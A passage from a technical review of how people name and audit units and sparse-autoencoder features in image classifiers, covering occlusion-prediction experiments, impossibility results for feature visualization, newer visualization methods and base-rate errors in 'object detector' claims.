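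The score for the main-object rule depends on how one handles unclear photographs. Three of the researchers judged which square hid more of the main object, but in 58 of the 180 trials they could not settle on one. They treated those answers as coin flips and averaged their three scores. A majority vote would have given the rule about 70 per cent, higher than the crowd workers scored in any condition. A person can therefore reach 67 per cent by following this rule, without knowing anything about the particular unit.

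The main-object rule probably works because many units in a network trained to label objects respond to parts of objects. It would fail for the units that matter most in a search for shortcuts. If a unit responds to water, "keep the duck visible" gives the wrong answer whenever the other square covers the water. Annotators who fall back on this rule will tend to name the object, and will judge the feature core when it is spurious. The published results don't separate units that respond to objects from those that respond to backgrounds, so they don't show how often this happens.

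### How far participants agreed

Two people can agree often just because each has only two options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the proportion of trials on which two people agree and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For people who choose each option half the time, p_e is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on 70 per cent of trials.

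The researchers calculated kappa between pairs of participants, and between participants and the rules. The highest value involving a participant was 0.40, the average agreement between people who had seen photographs and a rule based on saliency. That rule used a computer model of where people look to choose the image whose square hid the less eye-catching region. Between participants in the same condition, average kappa was 0.33 with photographs, 0.28 with no references and 0.14 with synthetic images.

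Accuracy alone would produce some agreement between participants. Two people who are each right 67 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on about 56 per cent of trials, for a kappa of about 0.12. Participants who saw synthetic images barely exceeded this. At 60 per cent accuracy, the expected kappa is 0.04, but participants without references reached 0.28. They knew nothing about the unit, so they presumably agreed because they shared habits such as favouring the image with the eye-catching part visible. Synthetic images seem to have weakened those habits without giving people a common idea of what the unit responds to.

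Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because they are more familiar with them. But consistent answers can still be wrong. The participants who agreed most with one another also agreed most with the saliency rule, which uses no information about the unit. If five annotators all call a unit "duck", the auditor may have learned only that people notice the duck first.

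### The size of the square and the choice of unit

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using the same size of square in every trial limits the test's precision. A square that covers a dog's eye also covers much of its face, so the test can't distinguish a unit that responds to eyes from one that responds to faces. The square can also be too small. In a picture of a duck on a wide pond, it can hide the whole duck but only a small part of the water, so the activation of a unit that responds to water would fall only a little wherever the square goes. This is a particular problem for shortcut audits, because many shortcuts are backgrounds such as grass, sky or snow.

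The results show that small differences in activation made the task harder. For each pair of queries, the researchers calculated

d = [f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)] / f(x)

where x is the uncovered photograph. Participants tended to be right more often when d was larger. The values of d varied widely, even though every photograph was among those that excited its unit most.

Accuracy also differed much more between units than between kinds of reference image. For most of the 18 units, it was close to chance or slightly above. Participants did very well on a unit in a late layer that seems to respond to yellow and black patterns, and clearly worse than chance on one in an early layer. Below-chance accuracy means people had a consistent but wrong idea about the unit. The average of 67 per cent is therefore a poor guide to any single name, and an auditor who wants to rely on a name has to test that unit.

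A second team found another flaw when it adapted the task for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* in 2023. The square that left the activation highest often landed on empty background, which made the answer obvious. In a pilot with 42 people, participants without references were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in the 2021 experiment. Accuracy was probably higher because the new study used output units, which stand for whole labels such as "broccoli" or "Nile crocodile". For these units, the image that keeps the object visible is nearly always the right choice. The team then moved the square that left the activation highest onto another object or a different part of the same object.

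In the harder version, which had 174 participants, people did not do significantly better with synthetic images made by the standard method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert than with no images. Images from the team's own method made the odds of a right answer about 2 to 2.5 times as high as with no images, and about 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as with the standard images. Participants found the vision transformer harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. The study did not test photographs, so it is unknown whether the improved images would help more than photographs. It is also unclear whether the improvement would extend to units in the middle of a network, whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

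### Removing or inserting the named thing

An auditor can edit the proposed cause into or out of a picture and measure the unit's activation, instead of judging the cause by eye. This test doesn't depend on the participants' habits, and the edit isn't limited to the square's fixed size. It can follow the outline of the duck or cover the whole pond.

*LINE* reports edits of this kind for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of places. When an image-editing model removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the activation of the units with those names fell to nearly zero. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a third unit. For these photographs, the results support the claim that the named object excites the unit, which top photographs alone could not have done. But a few examples don't show how often names pass the test.

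The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible traces, so an activation that stays high doesn't prove the name wrong. A large drop in activation can also mislead if removing the steam train also removes its smoke. An auditor could check for this by removing the smoke and leaving the train, or by removing another object of similar size.

Removal tests whether an object is necessary for the activation, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. If the activation collapses when an auditor removes the duck from the pond, the duck was necessary in that photograph, but the water may have been necessary too. If the activation rises when the auditor adds a duck to a photograph of a lawn, the duck is sufficient without the water. With both edits, the auditor can distinguish all four rows of the table of ducks and water.

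Insertion can also reveal causes that none of the top photographs contain. Hesse and colleagues show that a network can build a unit with a positive connection to one concept and a negative connection to another. For example, a unit might respond to ducks but be suppressed by grass. Its top photographs would show ducks on water, because ducks on grass would activate it less. Removing the water might change nothing, and only adding grass would reveal the suppression. The researchers recommend also looking at images that minimize the unit's activation and at images from other classes.

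These experiments measure how the unit responds when the image changes. Others alter the unit itself, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and measure the effect on the model's output. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that this second kind of experiment shows how important the unit is to the model, but not whether it encodes the concept it is named after.

Researchers can also test what the whole model relies on instead of studying a single unit. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that proposes visual attributes that might influence a model, designs image experiments to test them, and revises its explanation when the model's scores on new images don't match it. If the model relies on a shortcut, this test doesn't show which units carry it.

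### What excites a sparse autoencoder feature

Researchers usually interpret sparse autoencoder features, too, from the images that activate them most, so the same ambiguity arises. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argued that such interpretations need controlled experiments. They used the autoencoder to manipulate features and test ideas about how a model behaves.

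In vision transformers, a heatmap can mislead even when it accurately marks where a feature is most active. Transformers mix information between all the patches of an image, so the activation at one patch may depend on something on the other side of the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in a version of CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. One feature, which they call "Despair", fired only when spilled pills and a frowning face appeared together, but it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, so an annotator with only the heatmap would have looked there.

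The researchers traced each activation back through the network and scored every patch by its contribution. They checked the scores with an insertion test. Starting from a blank image, they added patches of the original photograph, highest-scoring first, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. This held across the layers they tested, and even features whose heatmaps were not misleading showed a modest improvement. A few patches on a blank background look nothing like an ordinary photograph, so the test shows what restores the activation under artificial conditions.

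The researchers also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for features whose most active patches did not match the patches responsible. These mismatches were rare in the early layers and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent of the features inspected. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. If the figure is roughly right, heatmaps point to the correct region for most features, but an annotator who works through dozens of late-layer features will find several whose heatmaps point to the wrong one.

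Knowing the right patch doesn't settle the name if the patch has several properties. Two features can respond to the same bird's wing, one to its colour and the other to the density of its markings. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tackled this by changing the feature and drawing the result. They multiply a feature's activation z in a patch by a factor γ and add only the resulting change to the model's original representation of that patch, h:

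h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where w is the direction that the autoencoder associates with the feature. A second network turns the altered representation back into an image. For one feature, the top photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but the bird's pose or the fact that it was flying would have fitted too. As the researchers raised the activation, the tail in the reconstructed image became whiter, which pointed to the colour.

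They then tested how much different kinds of evidence help predict a feature's activation. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to pick which of two new photographs activated a feature more, so the results may not carry over to people. The researchers chose pairs that the vision model represented similarly overall but that differed sharply in the feature's activation, so general resemblance was little help. They ran the test on four datasets with two vision models, using 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs each time.

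With only top-activating images and heatmaps, the judge was right between 61 and 75 per cent of the time. It did worst on datasets of bird species and car models, where several small details tend to appear together. Adding images that barely activated the feature raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Adding the reconstructions as well raised it by at most 2 more points in seven of the eight comparisons and slightly lowered it in the eighth. Most of the gain therefore came from the barely activating images, which are ordinary photographs that any auditor with a dataset can easily add.

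When Gu and colleagues fed the altered reconstructions back into the vision model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time. An image meant to show more of a feature can therefore activate it less. Some of the visible change may also come from the network that generates the image, as it can in feature visualizations that use a learned prior.

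## Why a maximally exciting image can misdescribe a unit, and what newer methods change

An image that maximizes a unit's activation shows where the unit's response peaks. An auditor needs to know how the unit responds to photographs, most of which activate it far less. In 2024 Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a unit's peak guarantees almost nothing about its other responses without further knowledge of the unit.

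### Two units with the same peak

Two hypothetical units each take a single number x between 0 and 1, such as the share of a picture that wire mesh fills. One has the activation f(x) = x and the other has g(x) = x⁵⁰. Both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so a person who sees only the extremes can't tell them apart. At x = 0.9, however, f gives 0.9 and g gives about 0.005. The name "wire mesh" fits both units when mesh fills the picture, but it would badly mislead an auditor about the x⁵⁰ unit, which would barely respond to an ordinary picture of a cougar behind a fence.

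Geirhos and colleagues work with whole images. They treat an image as a point in [0, 1]^d, where d is the number of pixel values, and a unit as a function f from images to activations between 0 and 1. In this idealized setting, a feature visualization gives the viewer

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which means the least and most exciting images and their activations. A decoder D is any rule for turning Φ(f) into a predicted activation for every image, and a person's judgement counts as one. The error ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ is the largest gap between the predicted and the real activation on any image.

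One decoder ignores the pictures and predicts the halfway value, (f_min + f_max)/2, for everything. Proposition 1 states that its error is never more than (f_max − f_min)/2. By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every function f in the classes the theorem covers, the same class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

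The proof compares two functions at the point halfway between x_min and x_max. One stays at the minimum until that point and then climbs, while the other has reached the maximum by then and stays there. Both give the viewer the same Φ, so the decoder must make the same prediction for both. At the halfway point the functions differ by their whole range, so any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. The example with x and x⁵⁰ works in much the same way. Their largest gap is about 0.90, near x = 0.92, so any prediction at that point is off by at least 0.45 for one of them.

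Theorem 2 shows that a viewer can't always do even the easier task of telling whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.9, for instance, f is near its maximum and g is near its minimum.

### Which functions escape the result

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues cover arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks that fit their training data as well as possible, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that never fall as their input rises. Knowing that a function is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, only reduces the error they prove unavoidable from half the function's range to a quarter.

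Knowing a function's minimum and maximum, and the inputs that produce them, determines its other values only if the function is known to be constant or a straight-line function of a single number, since two points fix a line. This no longer holds with two inputs. For example, when both inputs range from 0 to 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0.

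The impossibility proof has a partial exception for functions that can't change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. The proof requires L to be at least twice the average slope between the two extremes. If a viewer knows that L is smaller than this, the function can't stray as far from a straight line, and the viewer can use the extremes to tell which one a new image is closer to. Robust models tend to have smaller Lipschitz constants, which may help explain why people predicted the robust ResNet-50's units from synthetic images better than the ordinary model's.

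A size limit on the image can also help. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, f(x) = w·x, and the optimizer must keep ‖x‖ = ρ, as in the 2009 procedure, then the most exciting image is ρw/‖w‖. This is a rescaled picture of the weights, so it describes the unit fully.

This suggests that visualizations should work best for units that behave almost linearly. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in 84 units of Inception V1 for which they had people's prediction scores. They started the optimizer from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from step to step. People had scored higher on units whose gradient turned less in the first steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But their scores were unrelated to how far the optimizer's whole path deviated from a straight line, so the researchers treat the evidence as preliminary.

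### How far a worst-case result reaches

People who saw synthetic images in the 2020 experiments did much better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems, which prove that for each picture some unit exists that a viewer would misread, but don't prove that the unit on the screen is such a unit. An auditor needs to know how often training produces units like x⁵⁰ rather than units like x, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that open. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn, but concede that training on realistic data might make them rare.

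The theorems are also stricter than an audit needs to be, because they measure error on the worst possible image, which may be noise that no camera would produce. A decoder could be right about every photograph in ImageNet and still fail by this measure. The researchers say the result extends to average errors, but with constants that depend on d, which is about 150,000 for a standard 224-by-224-pixel colour image. An average error could therefore be far smaller than the worst one.

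Still, the 2023 experiments with less extreme queries suggest that the problem affects ordinary units. Synthetic reference images showing what excites a unit most gave people little help in judging images that excite it slightly less.

The case for preferring photographs comes from experiments with people, not from the theory. The photographs that most excite a unit also show only where a function is high. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the proofs extend to any method that shows a handful of such points, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ nearby.

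### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues also tested visualizations on an unmodified Inception V1. They reasoned that a picture meant to explain how the network processes cats should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They used output units because each one stands for a known class, so it is clear which photographs belong with it.

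They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each. In every layer they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. Write r_same for the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_diff for photographs of different classes, and r_vis for a visualization and a photograph of its class. The score for a layer is

S = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

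The score is 1 if the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as much as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

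Any synthetic picture differs from the photographs a network was trained on, and this alone might explain the low scores. To test this, the researchers recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, these unfamiliar photographs still resembled others of the same class much more than visualizations resembled photographs of their class, so an ordinary change of dataset does not by itself explain the low scores.

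A low score counts against a visualization because it means the network reaches the right output through different intermediate steps than it uses for photographs. The picture can then contain patterns that excite the unit but matter little when the network processes a photograph. Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat needn't have the colours and fine textures of a photograph. But the low scores continue into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good drawing of a cat should produce activations similar to those from a photograph of one.

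A picture could score high and still mislead viewers about what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass easily, and the viewer would name the unit "cow". Any photograph that strongly excites the unit would also pass, simply because it is a photograph, even if the viewer could not tell from it whether the unit responds to the cow or the grass.

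The check covered only one visualization method and the output units of one network, whereas auditors mostly name units inside the network. The correlation also compares activations position by position. Visualizations often repeat a motif across the frame, so some of the mismatch may come from where things appear in the image rather than what they are.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining the visualizations with photographs. They also showed that someone who controls a model can alter its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, which gives outside auditors another reason for caution.

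### Making the pictures more natural

Later methods are designed to keep the image closer to real photographs. The more a method relies on photographs, the less it can separate what causes the unit to activate from the things that usually appear with that cause.

The lightest constraint comes from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced a method called MACO. Its starting point is that the standard method gives vision transformers pictures with far more fine detail than photographs have. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore sets the magnitudes r to their average over ImageNet and lets the optimizer change only the phases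 φ:

x* = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ*))

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. During optimization the method also crops the image at random and adds noise.

The more natural pictures activated the units less strongly. When the developers removed the transparency mask, which hides unimportant areas, and then the crops and the noise, the pictures became less similar to real photographs, but the activation of the output units rose from 5.1 to 11.7. The developers also acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, which is the kind a shortcut audit looks for.

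*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches activations from real images instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the method takes the 50 image patches that excite the unit most, each from a different photograph, and records how strongly every channel in several layers responds to them. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both sets of activations, pairs them by rank, and penalizes the squared differences. A picture tiled with dog faces does badly because it produces more high activations than real patches do.

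With a picture made this way, we can no longer argue that everything in it is there because it raised the activation. If the top patches all show ducks on water, the optimizer may draw both, even if only the ducks activate the unit. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem and weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit, so that background channels have less influence. How well this separates ducks from water depends on the estimate. Such a picture should also do well on a layer-by-layer check, but that would be weak evidence for it, since the optimizer is set to produce activations like those of photographs.

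Their measurements also suggest that a "maximally exciting" image made by an older method with common settings may be far from the maximum on a network later than Inception V1. They compared synthetic images for 90 units of a ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. The synthetic image excited the unit more than the photograph in only about 31 per cent of pairings for the standard method and about 26 per cent for MACO, compared with 56 per cent for VITAL. On Inception V1, by contrast, synthetic images had excited units far more than the best photographs did.

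Other methods use a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes such a model produce images that excite the chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that many features are too fine-grained to describe in a prompt. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt and instead nudges the image at each denoising step to increase the feature's activation.

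Zhou and colleagues also object to looking for a single best image at all, because the most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. If every pixel value varies independently around a middle grey, for example, the single most probable image is plain grey, but every image anyone actually draws is speckled. They propose to sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly to favour exciting images. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to p. Raising β from zero moves the samples gradually from ordinary images to very exciting ones, so in principle a viewer could see what happens below the peak and tell a unit like x from a unit like x⁵⁰.

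The formula can't separate the duck from the water, though, because the factor e^(βs(x)) depends only on the activation. Two images that excite the feature equally keep the relative odds they have in nature. If most images that excite a water feature contain ducks, most samples will too. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that influence the model.

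### What people could do with the newer pictures

All three newer methods did better than older synthetic images in tests with people, but no study compared them with natural exemplars.

| Study | People | Task | Compared with | Photographs as a rival condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, 2023 | 191 recruited, 174 analysed | Predict the effect of covering part of a photograph | Standard method; no images | No |
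| Görgün and colleagues, ratings and names | 58 | Rate pictures; name them freely | MACO; DeepInversion, an older method | No |
| Görgün and colleagues, prediction | 42 | Predict the effect of covering part of a photograph | MACO; standard method; DeepInversion for output units | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4, plus 2 AI models | Describe and rate sets of pictures | MACO; DiffExplainer, a prompt-based method | No |

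MACO has the strongest evidence, because its study included a group that saw no images and asked participants to make predictions. However, the team excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, which may have made the results look better. Some of them may have been careless or misunderstood the task, but people also score below chance when a picture consistently misleads them, and an auditor would most want to know about those people.

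In the VITAL prediction test, people answered correctly 95 per cent of the time for units inside a ResNet-50 when shown VITAL's images, compared with 89 per cent for MACO and 87 per cent for the standard method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers. The standard method's score is far above those in the 2021 experiment, which suggests that the trials were easy. People may have got some answers right from the query images alone, but the test had no control group without visualizations to measure this.

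The ratings in the larger VITAL study are harder to interpret. In one task, participants scored how well a picture matched the patches that excite a unit most. VITAL builds its pictures from such patches, so a good match was likely whether or not the picture isolated what the unit responds to. In the free-naming task, which is closer to an auditor's work, participants described an unlabeled picture, and a text model measured how close their words were to the correct class. Descriptions of VITAL pictures came much closer than descriptions of the others. But the pictures were of output units, whose correct names the researchers already knew.

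Zhou and colleagues tested 100 sparse-autoencoder-like features from DINOv3. Four raters saw four pictures at a time, without knowing which method had made them, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a meaning. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, and the raters' descriptions agreed slightly more for its pictures. The researchers had matched all three methods to the activation of the top photographs, so the study didn't test whether samples at lower activations would help. The raters also didn't predict activations, and a generator that produces clear, coherent scenes could score high on clarity even when the shared meaning isn't what excites the feature.

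The 2020 finding that photographs work better for predicting responses to whole photographs therefore still stands. The newer pictures have a better chance of beating photographs at predicting the effect of covering part of an image, because in 2021 photographs did no better at that task than the standard synthetic images that MACO and VITAL have since outperformed. But the 2021 result came from units inside Inception V1, and MACO's advantage came from output units of other networks. To settle the question, a single experiment would need to show the newer pictures to one group and photographs to another, using the same units and queries.

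## Asking people for a name, and checking the name against the unit

An auditor writing a report has to name what a unit responds to, but most of the experiments so far only asked people to choose between images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked people to name what they saw in synthetic images of more than 3,000 units, and then compared the names with the photographs that activated those units.

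### Naming the units of AlexNet

The network was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. For each unit, the researchers made 100 synthetic images with a second network that generates realistic pictures, and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. Of the 3,299 panels, 256 came from conv5 (the last convolutional layer), 2,048 from fc6 (the first fully connected layer after it) and 995 from the output layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class. Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Those who said yes gave it a simple name, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish".

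The researchers analysed the names only for units in which at least 80 per cent of viewers saw an object, so the last three rows of this table cover only those units.

| | conv5 | fc6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units in which at least 80% of viewers saw an object | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Agreement between viewers on the name | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
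| Names matching the class of the most exciting photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Names matching the class with the highest relative average activation | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The output units provide a check on the method, because the right name for each is its class. When people saw an object in the panels for these units, they nearly always named it correctly. In conv5 they agreed with one another almost as often, but only about a third of their names matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

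Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy here, as it was in the experiment with covered photographs. Adding viewers helps if they make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but everyone who looked at a panel saw the same 100 images. If those images resemble dogs for some reason unrelated to the unit's usual behaviour, a sixth viewer will probably say "dog" too.

The conv5 figure is also very uncertain. Only about 11 units passed the 80 per cent test, and the standard error on the 34.1 per cent is 14.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 63 per cent. The fc6 figure comes from about 63 units and has a standard error of 5.9 points, so it is better evidence that people can agree on a name that the photographs don't support.

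### What a mismatch proves

A name can be right even if it doesn't match an ImageNet class. ImageNet has no class for human faces, for example, so a viewer who correctly named a unit "face" would be marked wrong whichever photograph activated the unit most. The class label also describes only the main subject of a photograph, and the unit may be responding to something else in it.

The two comparisons with photographs do not even agree with each other. The last row of the table uses a score that compares the average activation for a class, μ_A, with the average for all other images, μ_¬A:

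(μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

Viewers named one conv5 unit "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever. But the class with the highest score on this formula was "monitor". Gale and colleagues point out that the formula would give a class the maximum score of 1 even if only one of its images activated the unit, as long as no other image did. Neither the top photograph nor the top-scoring class can serve as the right answer for a hidden unit (one between the input and the output).

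The matching was also generous. The researchers counted "beer", "glass" and "drink" as the same answer, as well as "green peppers" and "apples" for a unit that responded most strongly to a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. An auditor could not treat peppers and apples as interchangeable, and stricter matching would probably have lowered both the agreement between viewers and the match with the photographs.

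Some of the 96 per cent of conv5 units counted as having no object may still have a pattern that people could describe, because the instructions told viewers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A unit that responds to stripes, for example, would have been put in this group. The viewers never saw photographs of what excited the unit, so the experiment can't show whether photographs would have produced better names.

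### The "Monarch butterfly" unit

By a common rule, a unit is an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 photographs that activate it most show the same object. Unit 1199 in AlexNet's fc6 layer easily meets this standard, since 59 of its top 60 photographs show Monarch butterflies. Gale and colleagues used this unit to show how much the rule leaves out.

Whether a unit counts as "active" depends on a threshold. Once an auditor has chosen one, two fractions describe how well a name fits:

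precision = photographs above the threshold that fit the name / all photographs above the threshold

recall = photographs above the threshold that fit the name / all photographs that fit the name

With the threshold set just below the top 60, precision is 59/60, or 0.98. But the researchers' collection contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so recall is 59/1,241, or 0.05. Someone who looks at the top photographs can estimate precision but learns nothing about the other 1,182 Monarch photographs, 72 of which did not activate the unit at all.

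Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but lets in far more of everything else. The collection had 721,536 photographs, of which about 597,000 left the unit at zero. Here is what happens if any activation above zero counts:

| Threshold | Photographs above it | Monarchs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 60 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Any activation | about 125,000 | 1,169 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

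At the lower threshold, the unit responds to 94 per cent of Monarchs and only about 17 per cent of other photographs. That may sound like a decent butterfly detector, but 99 per cent of the photographs that activate it show something else. The reason is the base rate, the share of all photographs that fit the name. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the share of non-fitting photographs that activate the unit, then

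precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b is 1,241/721,536, or about 0.0017. Because the collection has so few butterflies, 17 per cent of the other photographs comes to more than 120,000 false alarms. Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the share of active photographs that don't fit, which is 99 per cent here. Other researchers often use the term for f, which is 17 per cent.

The broader name "butterfly" would help only a little. ImageNet has six classes of butterfly, with at most about 7,800 training photographs in total. Even if all of them activated the unit, "butterfly" would fit only about 6 per cent of the photographs that activate it.

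A very strong activation is still excellent evidence that a photograph shows a Monarch. A weak activation raises the probability only from about 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, and the absence of a strong activation is very little evidence against a Monarch, since 95 per cent of Monarchs fall outside the top 60. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. An auditor could defend that description, whereas "Monarch detector" suggests that the unit reliably signals whether a Monarch is present.

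The researchers concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest the word might be reasonable if some threshold gave more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The most selective hidden units they found missed most of the relevant photographs, had a high rate of false alarms, or both. The best of them on one strict measure was a unit in the next layer that also responded to Monarchs, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch photographs did.

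These figures cover only photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. An auditor looking for shortcuts cares about the photographs a model gets wrong, and the unit may behave differently on those.

### A base-rate error in practice

It is easy to confuse f with the chance that a detection is wrong, and Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) do so in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They studied a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise scenes and used an automated procedure to name its units. They wanted to attach an error margin to each name so that a user could tell what the network had detected. For a unit named "buffet", 12.4 per cent of pictures without a buffet produced more than a fifth of the unit's maximum activation. From this they concluded that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases.

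That conclusion would be about right if half of all pictures showed a buffet. If only ten in a thousand do, the unit will respond at this level to about 123 of the other 990, so about 92 per cent of its detections will be wrong even if it responds to all ten buffets. To work out how often a name is wrong, an auditor needs to estimate how common the named thing is where the model will be used.

The measurements are useful when read as values of f. They show, for example, that a name is more reliable when several units must be active together. One unit named "skyscraper" responded at least slightly to 99 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 55 per cent of others. When Dalal and colleagues required four related units to respond at once, these figures fell to 81 and 13 per cent. One would expect this trade-off if the network spreads information about skyscrapers over many units.

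### Names that cover more than the evidence

The Monarch unit shows how far a name can go beyond the evidence. An auditor who sees 59 butterflies in the top 60 images and writes "responds to Monarch butterflies" is making a claim about 1,241 photographs, but the top images don't support that claim for 1,182 of them.

A name can also be too broad if it ignores which photographs it was based on. An automated method called Network Dissection had labelled 25 units in GoogLeNet as bus detectors using one set of images. Gale and colleagues checked those units on a different set, a sample of 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which belonged to the three bus classes. No unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly. The example pictures published with the original labels included a bus for 18 of the 25 units, but three of those 18 had no buses in their ImageNet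 top 100. Some of these photographs may have contained buses despite having other class labels, but someone who had started from ImageNet would probably not have named those three units "bus".

The result for the "buffet" unit also varied with the image collection. The 12.4 per cent figure came from pictures found through Google Images. In the ADE20K scene collection, 25.8 per cent of photographs without a buffet passed the same threshold.

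Sometimes a name leaves out a condition. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a unit that responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass without animals nearby. The name "grass" would fit every highlighted patch in the unit's top images, but someone relying on it would wrongly expect the unit to respond to most lawns. The difference matters to an auditor because a model that reacts to grass only when an animal is present is unlikely to mistake an empty field for a cow.

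The phrase "the airplane unit" can suggest that a network has only one such unit. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that Network Dissection linked as many as 37 units in one ResNet to "airplane". A reader who sees only one of them in a report may assume that the network's information about airplanes is concentrated in that unit, and that removing it would remove the information.

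### How far people agree when they describe every unit

The high agreement in the AlexNet experiment came from a small selection of units in which nearly everyone had already seen an object. Agreement is much lower when people have to describe every unit they are given. For the 2022 paper that describes the grass unit, people described about 20,000 units from seven vision models, including AlexNet, ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. Each person saw the 15 images that excited a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised those regions in one sentence. Three people described each unit, giving about 60,000 descriptions. Each description took roughly 30 seconds and paid eight cents.

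To measure agreement, the researchers used BERTScore, which has a language model compare the meanings of the words in two sentences. Identical sentences score 1, and average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the vision model. These scores are not percentages, and they understate agreement when two people word the same idea differently. For one AlexNet unit, people wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", which an auditor could easily reconcile.

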